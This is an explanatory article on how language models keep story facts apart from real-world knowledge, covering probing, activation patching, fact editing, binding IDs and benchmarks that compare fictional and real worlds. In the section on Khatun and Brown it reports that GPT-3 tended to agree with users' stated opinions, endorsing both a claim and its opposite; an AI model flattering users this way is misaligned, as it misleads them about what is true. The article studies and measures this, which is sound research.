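# How language models keep track of fictional worlds that contradict reality

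## What it would mean for a story's facts to be kept apart or written over

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of text and then writes by predicting, over and over, what comes next. Much of what people give these models to read is fiction, and fiction often disagrees with the world. A very short case:

> In this story the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. Mara the baker lives in Rome and Tomas the sailor lives in Oslo. One night the tower is carried to Oslo.

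A language model can tell a reader that the Eiffel Tower ends up in Oslo in a story, and then that the real tower stands in Paris. These answers don't show how the model keeps track of the two locations. It might represent both cities and mark each as belonging to the story or to reality. It might represent both without marking them, and answer with whichever is represented more strongly. Or the story's city might replace the real one for as long as the story lasts.

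A story fact is anything that holds in the fiction, whether or not it also holds in reality. The tower's location is also a contradicting fact, because it conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. Mara and Tomas contradict nothing, since they exist only in these three sentences. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) treats the two abilities the story requires, world knowledge and situation tracking, as separate. Situation tracking means following the entities in a text, their relations and the states they pass through. In human readers, it produces what psychologists call a situation model. Researchers who study language models mostly call it entity tracking. The tower requires both abilities at once, and they give different locations for it.

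### What happens inside the model as it reads

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model in the Llama family needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine what each layer does and are the same for every text. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute from a particular text, so they differ between a story about Rome and a story about Madrid.

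A layer has two working parts. Attention lets one token position draw information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position alone and, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, often does the recalling of facts. Both parts add their results to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. If *h*₀ is the token's starting vector and *a* and *m* are the contributions of attention and the MLP, then after layer ℓ the stream holds (leaving out a rescaling step)

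*h*ℓ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*ℓ + *m*ℓ).

Because the formula is a sum, a later layer can "overwrite" what an earlier layer added only by adding something else. If an early layer has added a representation of Paris, a later layer can cancel it by adding its opposite, or leave it there and add a representation of Rome strong enough that Paris no longer affects the result. A third possibility is that no layer adds Paris in the first place.

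Attention also runs in only one direction, so each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not on later ones. At the story's first "Eiffel Tower", the model has processed "In this story" but has not reached "Rome". The activations there may contain information about the tower's location, but they cannot include the fact that the story places it in Rome, and nothing later in the text will change them. At the word "tower" in the last sentence, all the earlier text is available, including "Rome".

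### Reading the activations and changing them

Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations at that later "tower" encode the story's city. They write several thousand stories with the same structure but other landmarks and cities, run the model on each, and save the vector at one layer and one position. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on most of the stories to predict the city from the vector, then test its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the saved vector, *W* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters, and *g* turns the resulting scores into a choice.

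High accuracy shows that the city can be decoded from the activations, but the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warned against reading more into it than that. One problem particularly affects the real fact. The activations at "Eiffel Tower" are bound to contain the name, so a probe trained on that name with the label "Paris" can output Paris from the name alone, whether or not the model recalled the city. Testing the probe on landmarks that were not in its training data avoids this problem. Barez and colleagues also describe a control in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. A probe that merely memorises names does well on both sets of labels, so the difference shrinks.

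The opposite mistake is to treat a failed probe as proof that the information is absent. The probe may be too simple, or the researchers may have picked the wrong layer. How the model encodes something may also change as a text goes on. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end.

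Even a sound probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used prompts that list several pairs of an entity and an attribute, add distracting words, and then ask for one entity's attribute. The link between an entity and its attribute, as between Mara and baker, is called binding. On the trials that the open model gpt-oss-20B got wrong, a probe still identified the right attribute 73% of the time. This result does not establish where the error arose, or that the model had the answer and lost it before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample, in which a model picks whichever of two options it scores higher. It always scores the first at 0, and it scores the second at −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is. It therefore picks the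 first every time and is wrong whenever the second is correct. Yet the correct option can always be worked out from the second score, so no information was lost before the output.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt, replaces some of the activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer changes. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes the second prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", with Rome. Copying in the layer-20 activation vector from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to Paris, so that one vector was enough to carry the location over.

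Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant of the technique to find where real facts like this one come from. They scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model could no longer complete it correctly, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at just the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed most there, and attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the Space Needle while the model processes its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies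 the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

Patching traces only the differences between two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, so what it can show depends on the pair. Patching between the tower story and a version that puts the tower in Madrid can find where the model represents the story's city. It cannot find where the model represents Paris, the tower's real city, because that is the same for both prompts. To find that, a researcher needs a pair in which the story's city stays fixed and the real one varies, such as "In this story the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" and "In this story Big Ben stands in Rome". This second pair is less clean, since the two landmarks differ in much besides their location.

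The direction of a patch affects what it shows. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish putting activations from an intact run into a corrupted one, which shows which activations are sufficient to restore an answer, from putting corrupted activations into an intact run, which shows which are necessary. The results can differ sharply when a model has two routes to the same fact, because corrupting either route alone changes nothing and makes both look unimportant. Some components also compensate when others fail, in one study offsetting about 70% of the loss. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and of the measure of success can change the result too. A patch can also push the network into states that it never reaches on ordinary text.

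### What reading can change, and what only training can

Reading a story does not change a model's weights. The model produces each token using only its trained weights and the text of the prompt, so if the story is removed from the prompt, no trace of the Roman tower remains. Overwriting during a story can therefore happen only in the activations. A person can revise a belief about the world after one sentence, but Mahowald and colleagues point out that a lasting revision in a language model requires finding and changing the right weights.

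An experiment by Meng and colleagues gives an idea of what a model's output might look like if a story's facts were thoroughly written over the real ones. They changed the weights of one MLP so that the Eiffel Tower's location became Rome. The edited model then generated text that called the tower "the symbol of Rome" and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. When they changed attention weights instead, the model's output repeated that the tower is in Rome but elsewhere still described it as a symbol of France.

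Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, made a similar edit in the small model Gemma-2-2B and compared its internal features, meaning recognisable patterns of activation, before and after. The edit changed a good deal more than one city's name. New features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of the tower's name, where the edit was made, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. Some of these respond to Romulus and Remus or to Caesar and his legions. The features that vanished were mostly in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, and included ones for the French Revolution and for French port cities. This inventory is incomplete, because Friedman and Song identified the edited model's features using a dictionary built for the original model, which fitted the edited one only moderately well.

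A model holds a false statement less firmly when it comes from the prompt than when it comes from training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that when an ordinary model goes along with a false statement in the prompt, it almost always names the prompt as its source. A model trained on thousands of documents asserting the same thing tends to present it as its own knowledge.

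The distinction between weights and activations needs two qualifications. Some experimental models, such as the one in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), update their weights as they read. And in *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show that, for the standard combination of attention and an MLP, running the model with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context after a small change to the MLP's weights. In that sense, the story acts like an edit to the weights that lasts only as long as the prompt. The equivalence does not settle whether that edit overwrites what the model knows about Paris.

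Models also learn about established fictional universes in training. A prompt doesn't need to explain that Harry Potter goes to school at Hogwarts, because that fact is already parametric knowledge, stored in the same weights as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The Roman tower exists only in the prompt. Experimenters deliberately separate these two kinds of fiction. Sutradhar and Roger test models on Hogwarts and also on the Ondari River, which they made up. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates statements about words from Dothraki and Na'vi, invented languages that a model may well recognise, from statements about things it has never seen. For worlds described in the prompt, *SynthWorlds* (2025) presents matching sets of facts under real names, where parametric knowledge can help, and under invented names, where it cannot.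 The tower story contains both conditions. Questions about Mara and Tomas test how well a model follows a text when it has no other knowledge to use, and questions about the tower test what changes when it does have such knowledge.

### Three outcomes for the tower

Stop the story before the night of the move, so that the only rivals are Rome, from the text, and Paris, from the weights.

Under *separate storage*, both cities can be recovered, each tied to its own world. From the same activations, a probe for the story's locations should return Rome and a probe for real locations should return Paris. The model should answer Rome about the story and Paris about reality, even when the wording changes or the story grows longer. Patching from the Madrid twin should change the story answer to Madrid and leave the real answer as Paris. It should also be possible to patch the label that marks a question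 as being about the story. Replacing those activations with the ones that mark a question as being about reality should change the answer from Rome to Paris.

*Competition* means that the model represents both cities but doesn't mark which world each belongs to. Probes should detect both Rome and Paris but not reliably match each to its world. The model then answers with the stronger city, whichever world the question is about. If Rome is stronger, the model will also put the real tower in Rome, and if Paris is stronger, it will put the story's tower in Paris. Both errors are leakage, in opposite directions. Their frequency should depend on factors irrelevant to the right answer, such as how famous the landmark is or how often the story repeats "Rome". A patch that strengthens one city should weaken the other in both answers, and the Madrid patch should now affect the answer about reality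 too.

Separate storage and competition can be hard to tell apart, because activations may contain a label that a probe can read but the model never uses. Probe results would then suggest separate storage, even though the answers leaked as they do under competition. Only patching the label could show whether it affects the answers.

*Overwriting* means that the real fact can't be recovered from the activations while the story is in force. The probe for the story's city should succeed, and the one for real locations should do no better than chance on landmarks outside its training data. If a researcher moves the tower's activations from the story into a neutral prompt about another landmark, the model should output Rome and never Paris. Putting back activations from a prompt without the story should make it output Paris again. This is the hardest of the three outcomes to establish, because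 the evidence for it is a failure to find the real fact.

If the story's facts overwrite the real ones, the model should answer Rome when asked about the story, and also when asked about reality if the story still governs how it processes the question. But a question such as "Where does the Eiffel Tower really stand?" names the tower again, so the MLPs, whose weights still store Paris, can recall it from the new tokens. The model can therefore answer correctly about reality even if Paris has vanished from every activation on the story's own tokens. To find out whether Paris survived there or was recalled again, a researcher has to examine those tokens before the question arrives, or block the second recall by patching.

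The outcome can also vary within a model. At the first "Eiffel Tower", only Paris may be present. At the later "tower", the middle layers may recall Paris while attention brings in Rome from the first sentence, and both may remain present for several layers. At the end of a question about the story, the last layers have to select one city, and a probe may find only Rome there. A single run could therefore look like separate storage or competition at layer 15 and like overwriting at the last layer. Finding only Rome in the last layer, just before the model outputs "Rome", is weak evidence that the story erased anything.

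## Asking the model about the story world and the real one

Researchers need to know how a model answers plain questions before they look for Paris in its activations. Psychologists studying human readers also began with questions. In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) gave people a short story called "The Kidnapping", whose characters talk about real-world topics. Half of the characters' assertions about these topics are false, for example that most forms of mental illness are contagious. The readers then judged whether such statements were true in the real world. Their judgments took longer when the story had contained the false version, as Appel and Richter (2007) recount in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that story facts had entered the readers' beliefs. Their second experiment showed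 that readers also kept the story's information partly separate, and they proposed that people form a hybrid of merged and separate representations.

Because the first experiment measured time, it could detect the story's influence even on statements that a reader judged correctly. A language model does the same amount of computation for every token, so we can detect the influence from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens instead. If the probability of "Paris" as the answer about the real tower falls from 0.99 before the story to 0.70 after it, the story has had an effect even though the answer is still right.

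In humans, fiction also seems to influence real-world beliefs more as time passes. Appel and Richter had 81 people read either a story with true and false assertions or a control story. The false assertions shifted beliefs right after reading, and shifted them further in a group tested two weeks later. One explanation is that people forget the source of a piece of information before they forget the information itself. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, list three things that could keep fact and fiction apart in memory: judging whether the content is plausible, remembering its source, and a direct link from the memory to the concept of fiction. They also point out that a novel mixes real and invented elements, so each piece of information needs its own status as fact or fiction. A language model that stored Rome and Paris separately would therefore need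 something like a link to the concept of fiction for each fact about the tower, not just one label for the whole text.

### Four questions about one story

If the tower story again stops before its last sentence, the tower is in Rome. Four questions then test most of what a reader should be able to do with the story.

| Question | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the story, which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome | Paris |
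| In reality, which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome |
| In the story, which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | France |
| In the story, what metal is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron | "The story doesn't say" |

No single question is enough, because a model can answer any one of them correctly for the wrong reason. A model that ignores the story answers Paris, Paris, France and iron, and gets two of the four right. A model that treats the story as fact answers Rome, Rome, Italy and iron, and gets only the second question, about reality, wrong. A model can answer the first question by copying the nearest city name, but the third requires it to infer a consequence of the contradicting fact. A model that applies none of its real-world knowledge to the story can answer the first two questions correctly and still be unable to answer the fourth.

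A useful variant of the third question is "Which of the two characters lives in the same city as the tower?" The answer, Mara, follows from the text alone, whereas "Italy" also requires knowing where Rome is. If a model answers "Mara" and then puts the tower in France, it can evidently combine two story facts but has trouble combining a story fact with a real one.

Each question should go in a new conversation that contains only the story. Otherwise, the answer "Rome" to the first question becomes part of the prompt for the second. The question about reality also needs a baseline without the story. If the model gets the tower's real location wrong there, a wrong answer after the story is not evidence of leakage.

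### Why the story's tower is made of iron

The fourth question has an answer even though the text doesn't address the subject. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in *Truth in Fiction* (1978). Nothing in the Sherlock Holmes stories rules out a third nostril, but a reader who gave Holmes one would have misunderstood them. So what is true in a story must include more than what the text states.

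Lewis's solution uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. It considers only the worlds in which someone tells this story as known fact rather than fiction. The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome in all of them, but it is made of iron in some and sugar in others, because the text permits both. A claim is true in the story if at least one of these worlds where it holds is closer to the real world than every one where it fails. An iron tower in Rome departs less from reality than a sugar one, so the story's tower is iron. By the same reasoning, Rome is still in Italy, so the third question also depends on Lewis's rule.

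He also offered a second version, which measures closeness to what the author's community commonly believed instead of to the actual world. The two versions can disagree about "The Speckled Band", where Holmes concludes that a snake killed its victim by climbing down a bell rope. If real snakes of that species cannot climb ropes, the first version implies that Holmes got the case wrong. Under the second, he is still right, provided that Conan Doyle's readers didn't know the snake couldn't climb ropes. Researchers testing a language model can avoid this disagreement by asking about facts that are both true and widely believed.

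Some real facts make poor questions because they are too closely tied to what the story changes. The real tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. In the story, either the fair took place in Rome or the tower was moved there afterwards. It is hard to say which departs less from reality, so a model that gives an uncertain answer has not made a mistake. A question about the tower's metal is better because the metal doesn't depend on the location.

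### What to write the stories about

Only stories that change the properties of real things, like the tower, contradict facts about the real world, so any test for leakage needs them. But the model associates many other things with the real name, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a particular remembered fact or from a general tendency to produce familiar words.

Invented names like Mara's remove that pull, but a test that uses only invented names contains no conflict with reality.

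*SynthWorlds* has two parallel corpora that can be compared directly, one with real names and one with invented names. Both come from about 161,000 connected facts in the public database Wikidata. Names are changed consistently, so Geoffrey Hinton is always Caleb Ardent, and when Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. General knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors, still holds in the invented world. Both versions require the same reasoning, so a difference in scores should come from the names. But the version with real names is true, so the design measures how much parametric knowledge helps, not how much it interferes.

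Whole science-fiction stories are the most natural test material, because their authors wrote them for readers rather than for an experiment, but they are also the least controlled. They contain many facts that contradict reality, spread over thousands of words. A published story may also have been in the training data, so a model could answer questions about it correctly from memory.

### The first tests, on models now long superseded

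Li, Yu and Ettinger (2022), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, asked five early models something close to the first two questions. The models read suppositions such as "If cats had liked vegetables, they would be cheaper to keep." The next sentence was about what families would feed their cats, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "carrots" and "fish" as the last word. In another condition, the sentence after the same supposition began with "In reality", so "fish" became the right answer. The researchers used 128 items from an experiment on human readers and generated another 10,720. The table gives the share of the generated items in which the model gave the higher probability to the word that fits the supposition, such as "carrots".

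| Model | Inside the supposition | After "In reality" | Without any supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% | 14.7% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% | 36.6% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% | 31.5% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% | 35.2% |

For four of the five models, the words "In reality" made little difference. "Vegetables" had appeared nearby and made "carrots" more likely, whichever world the sentence was about. Only GPT-3 changed its answers substantially, and even there "carrots" won almost twice as often after "In reality" as with no supposition. On the smaller set, GPT-3 dropped only from 68.8% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that the generated items were easier because the misleading word was farther from the answer.

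Li and colleagues also found that the stronger a model's initial leaning towards "fish", the more often it got the supposition right. This is hard to explain if the real fact and the supposed one simply compete, because the supposition should then lose most often where the model's leaning towards the real fact is strongest. They suggest that well-known facts also turn up more often in training texts that imagine them being different. A model that is good at predicting what cats eat may also be good at predicting what goes with vegetables, in which case the result has little to do with keeping worlds apart.

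*L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) asked both questions about longer texts, seven works of science fiction averaging some 16,000 tokens. It used 64 true-or-false statements, such as that we cannot get to the centre of the Earth. The model judged each one twice, once by the world of the document and once by real-world knowledge. An and colleagues added the second round because weak open models were doing suspiciously well on the first. A model that readily asserts falsehoods will answer "true" to the statement that humans have invented the time machine, which is correct if they have done so in the novel.

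They call accuracy about the story loyalty and accuracy about reality factuality, and they report the average of the two. GPT-4 scored 74.99, Claude 1.3 scored 72.65 and GPT-3.5 scored 64.84. With 128 answers per model, the gap between the first two is three answers. The average also obscures how well a model separates the story from reality, which matters most here. On statements where the two disagree, a model that always gives the story's answer gets 100 for loyalty and 0 for factuality, and a model that ignores the story gets 0 and 100. Both average 50, the same as guessing. A score of 75 could mean that a model sometimes confuses story and reality in both directions, or that it is perfect on one measure and does no better than guessing on the other. According to An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 tended to fall back on knowledge from its training. It did better, at 71.09, when a search program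 gave it only the four most relevant passages instead of as much of the story as fit within its 16,000-token limit, so part of its difficulty may have been finding the right passage in a long text.

Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, tested whether models' answers about reality are stable. They gave nine models 885 statements, ranging from plain facts to conspiracy theories and stereotypes, each in five wordings. Some wordings were neutral questions about whether the statement was true, and others began with the user's opinion that it was true or false. Only two models, zephyr-7b-alpha and GPT-4 Turbo, were reasonably consistent. GPT-3 understood the questions but tended to agree with the user, so it endorsed both a claim about affirmative action and its opposite.

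None of this involved a story, but it affects how to interpret a model's answers about reality. If those answers already change with the wording of the question, a wrong answer after a story need not be leakage from the story. The model might have given the same answer without the story, or it might be giving the answer the user seems to want. Researchers can account for this by asking the question in several wordings, with and without the story, and counting only the difference between the two sets of answers as leakage.

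Khatun and Brown also had four of the models write stories in which a given statement was true, for instance that unicorns exist. When the statement was fictional, the story began in the real world, without unicorns, until someone went into the jungle and found one. None of the stories was set in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary. Khatun and Brown take this as a sign that the models had no world state they could alter. The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion, since human authors often use the same one.

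### Working out what else would change

Much newer models had trouble with the third question, about consequences. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question related to the tower story: if Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

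The tests used chains of cause and effect with yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model had to assume that one event causes another and then judge a further causal claim. When the assumption agreed with the models' existing knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 90–100%. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to 60–75%. When it contradicted their knowledge, such as that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy was close to 50%. Extra training on 160 such problems raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 90% on new information but barely helped with contradictions.

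A chance-level score from GPT-5 is surprising, and the questions may be partly responsible. In one example, the model must assume that heavy rain expands deserts and then judge whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The intended answer is yes, because deserts have cacti. But the assumption doesn't cancel the other effects of heavy rain, and a sensible person might reply that it would drown the cacti. This is another case of Lewis's problem, that one altered fact does not determine what else changes. Asking which country the tower is in is a better test, because almost everyone would agree on the answer. The experiment is still good evidence that contradiction is harder than novelty, since the same models did better when the assumption was merely odd.

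Yamin and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on an artificial world, so that no later training in factual accuracy could interfere. These models first learned the world's facts and then practised on suppositions that changed one of them. They learned to repeat whatever a supposition mentioned rather than to recognise when it mattered. They never did well when it was irrelevant, as in a question about the Eiffel Tower after the supposition that New York is in Canada. When suppositions were part of the training from the start, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type of question, and it got there faster if a special token marked each supposition. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to apply a supposition only to the questions it affects, given early practice. Ordinary training text offers plenty of practice because it is full of novels and hypotheticals, although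 it seldom labels them as clearly.

### How much real names help

To put a number on the benefit of familiar names, *SynthWorlds* defines the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = *P*_R − *P*_S,

where *P*_R is a model's performance on the version with real names and *P*_S its performance on the version with invented ones. The 1,200 questions each require combining several facts, such as who gave his name to the city where a certain actor was born. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

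Without any documents, the six models scored around 20 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones, a gap of about 20 points. Letting a search program fetch documents raised both scores but widened the gap slightly for most models, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap shrank, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they received ten documents, including all the necessary ones and some irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared or reversed. Much of the disadvantage of an invented world therefore came from failing to find the right documents. The tower story is most like the last condition because the whole story fits in the prompt.

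A second task shows more directly that the models drew on outside knowledge, and that they did so less when they could see more text. A model had to get from one page to another by following links, and the researchers searched its written reasoning for names that had not appeared on any page it had visited. In the version with real names, GPT-5-mini used at least one such name in 48% of its steps when it could see only the links, and in 35% when it could see the full text of each page. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share fell from 60% to 15%.

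Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent of these comparisons, *MemoReason*, in which the model always receives the document. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote twelve questions for each, and produced ten fictitious versions of every article with different names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version coherent, for example by preserving the order of events and keeping lifespans plausible. The best of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, answered 95.67% of the questions correctly on the real articles and 92.30% on the fictitious ones. Its error rate was therefore 1.78 times as high on the fictitious articles. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

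The gap between scores on real and fictitious articles was wider for the version of the small model OLMo-3 that writes out its reasoning. That version beat the one that doesn't by 15.00 points on the real articles but by only 12.62 on the fictitious ones.

The wrong answers are more informative. If models skipped the reasoning and recalled the real answer, their mistakes on the fictitious articles should often match it, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their mistakes on reasoning questions did. Tighidet and colleagues rightly conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors. Leakage may be more common for the tower, because the story still calls it the Eiffel Tower, whereas a fully fictitious article removes the famous names, which are the best cue for recalling the real facts.

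Articles with only some of the names and numbers replaced are closer to the tower example, because they give familiar things unfamiliar properties. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards a half, then partly recovered. Familiarity alone can't explain the recovery, since the text keeps getting less familiar as more of it is replaced. A partly real world seems to be harder for these models than a wholly invented one, most likely because the text conflicts with what they learned in training. Finding out how that conflict produces a wrong answer requires looking inside the model.

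Unlike the tower test, *MemoReason* counts a refusal as correct when the document leaves something out. That is sensible for a report or a contract, but for a story, Lewis's rule makes "iron" the right answer and "The story doesn't say" a failure to read it as fiction. A model trained to stick to its documents may therefore refuse the fourth question even though it has learned what the tower is made of. The question should be about what a reader would assume, so that "The story doesn't say" no longer answers it.

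### What right answers leave open

None of these tests includes all four questions about the same story, so they do not show how often a model answers all four correctly. Even if a model did so every time, its answers would not show whether it stores the two cities separately or lets them compete.

A small calculation shows how competition could produce the right answers. Suppose the model gives Rome a score of 5 because the city is in the prompt and Paris a score of 4 because the weights supply it, but keeps no record of which world either city belongs to. The words "in the story" add 2 to anything from the prompt, and "in reality" adds 2 to anything from the weights. Rome then wins the question about the story by 7 to 4, and Paris wins the question about reality by 6 to 5. The country follows from whichever city scores higher, and the metal has only one candidate, so all four answers are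 correct.

Unlike separate storage, this arrangement can let the story override reality. If the story repeats "Rome" until its score reaches 8, Rome beats Paris by 8 to 6 even when the question is about reality. Researchers can test for this failure by, for instance, gradually weakening the question's reference to reality. If leakage from the story grows steadily as they do so, that is good evidence of competition. A lack of leakage is weaker evidence against competition, because the question's wording might add 20 points instead of 2, and then no ordinary story would raise Rome's score above Paris's.

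Putting two stories into one prompt is a harder test. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome in one story and Madrid in the other, favoring everything in the prompt would help both cities equally. A model that answers correctly about each story must have some way of connecting each city with its own story. Correct answers still would not show that the model links Paris to reality in the same way, because it might just use Paris whenever no story applies.

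Right answers also don't rule out overwriting, because the weights can supply Paris again when the question about reality names the tower. Even a drop in the probability of "Paris" would not show whether overwriting had happened, because the drop could arise on the tower's own tokens in the story or only at the end of the question, and the output would look the same in both cases.

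## How the model attaches attributes to characters and objects

The sentence "Mara is a baker and Tomas is a sailor" would contain the same words if the two traded jobs, so a model that stored only which words it had read could not tell who does what. Its activations need to link "Mara" with "baker" and not with "sailor", which is known as the binding problem. No training text describes these two people, so the weights can't provide the link and the model has to create it while reading. It also has to link the tower with Rome, even though the weights already link the tower with a different city.

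### A shared label for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied the problem with short texts about where people live. In one text, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked the model, usually LLaMA-30b, which city one of the two lives in. They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label called a binding ID, with 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. The activations at "Alice" then contain the name and the ID 0, and those at "France" contain the country and the same ID. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches hers.

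The binding function Γ_E(e, k) gives the activations for entity e with ID k, and Γ_A(a, k) gives those for attribute a with ID k. If Mara is a baker and Tomas is a sailor, each character shares an ID with their job, so the activations are Γ_E(Mara, 0), Γ_A(baker, 0), Γ_E(Tomas, 1) and Γ_A(sailor, 1).

This account predicts *factorizability*, meaning that the model stores everything it uses about an attribute at that attribute's own token. If a researcher replaces the activations at "baker" with those at "cook" from another story of the same form, the model should answer that Mara is a cook, and its answer about Tomas should stay the same. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern with countries. When they replaced both the first person and the first country, the model paired the new person with the new country, and it gave all the candidates roughly equal scores when asked about the original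 person. They kept the activations at later tokens fixed so that the replacements couldn't affect those tokens.

The account also predicts *position independence*, meaning that the model should compare IDs regardless of where they appear in the text. Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's representation of each token's position, gradually shifting the two people until they had swapped places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

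They then proposed a simple form for the binding functions:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here *f* represents the content and *b* is a vector that represents the ID. A single activation mixes the two, but the difference between two IDs, Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0), is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activations of first attributes from those of second attributes and averaged the differences over 500 samples, so that the countries cancelled out.

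For Mara and Tomas, swapping the attributes' IDs means adding Δ_A at "baker" and subtracting it at "sailor":

f_A(baker) + b_A(0) + Δ_A = f_A(baker) + b_A(1)

f_A(sailor) + b_A(1) − Δ_A = f_A(sailor) + b_A(0)

The text still reads "Mara the baker", but the activations at "baker" now contain Tomas's ID. If asked what Mara's job is, the model should answer that she is a sailor. Swapping the characters' IDs instead should have the same effect. Swapping both sets of IDs should bring back the original answer, because Mara and "baker" then share an ID again, this time 1.

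The results for people and countries fit these predictions almost perfectly. The table gives the accuracy of the model's answers, measured against the original text.

| Question about | No swap | Attributes' IDs swapped | Entities' IDs swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. The text never names the capitals that were the correct answers, so after the swap the model had to recall the capital of a country that the text assigns to someone else. A link in the activations can evidently direct what the model recalls from its weights. Working out that the tower in the story is in Italy requires the same combination of a link and recalled knowledge.

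Binding vectors from other tasks also work on the country task, though less accurately. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 0.33, vectors from the country task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for vectors from a task about fruit, 0.71 for coloured shapes and only 0.47 for biographies. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, although in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter version of the swap, which estimates the ID vectors from half of the entities and applies them to the other half. Because the names in the test are new, a successful swap can't depend on information the vectors contain about particular names.

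### The label follows the order of introduction

Feng and Steinhardt used numbers only to name the IDs, but Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the activations represent an order. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and asked what one box contained. They collected the activations at the box's name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction ordered the boxes by their position in the list.

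Moving the activations one step along this direction at layer 8 changed the model's answer for the contents of Box Z from coffee to the stone, and two steps changed it to the map. Three steps should have produced the next object, a coat, but produced the map again. In three lists for which Dai and colleagues give every answer, 15 of 18 edits led to the expected object. Across 1,000 texts for each of several relations, each object's score peaked at roughly the matching number of steps. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

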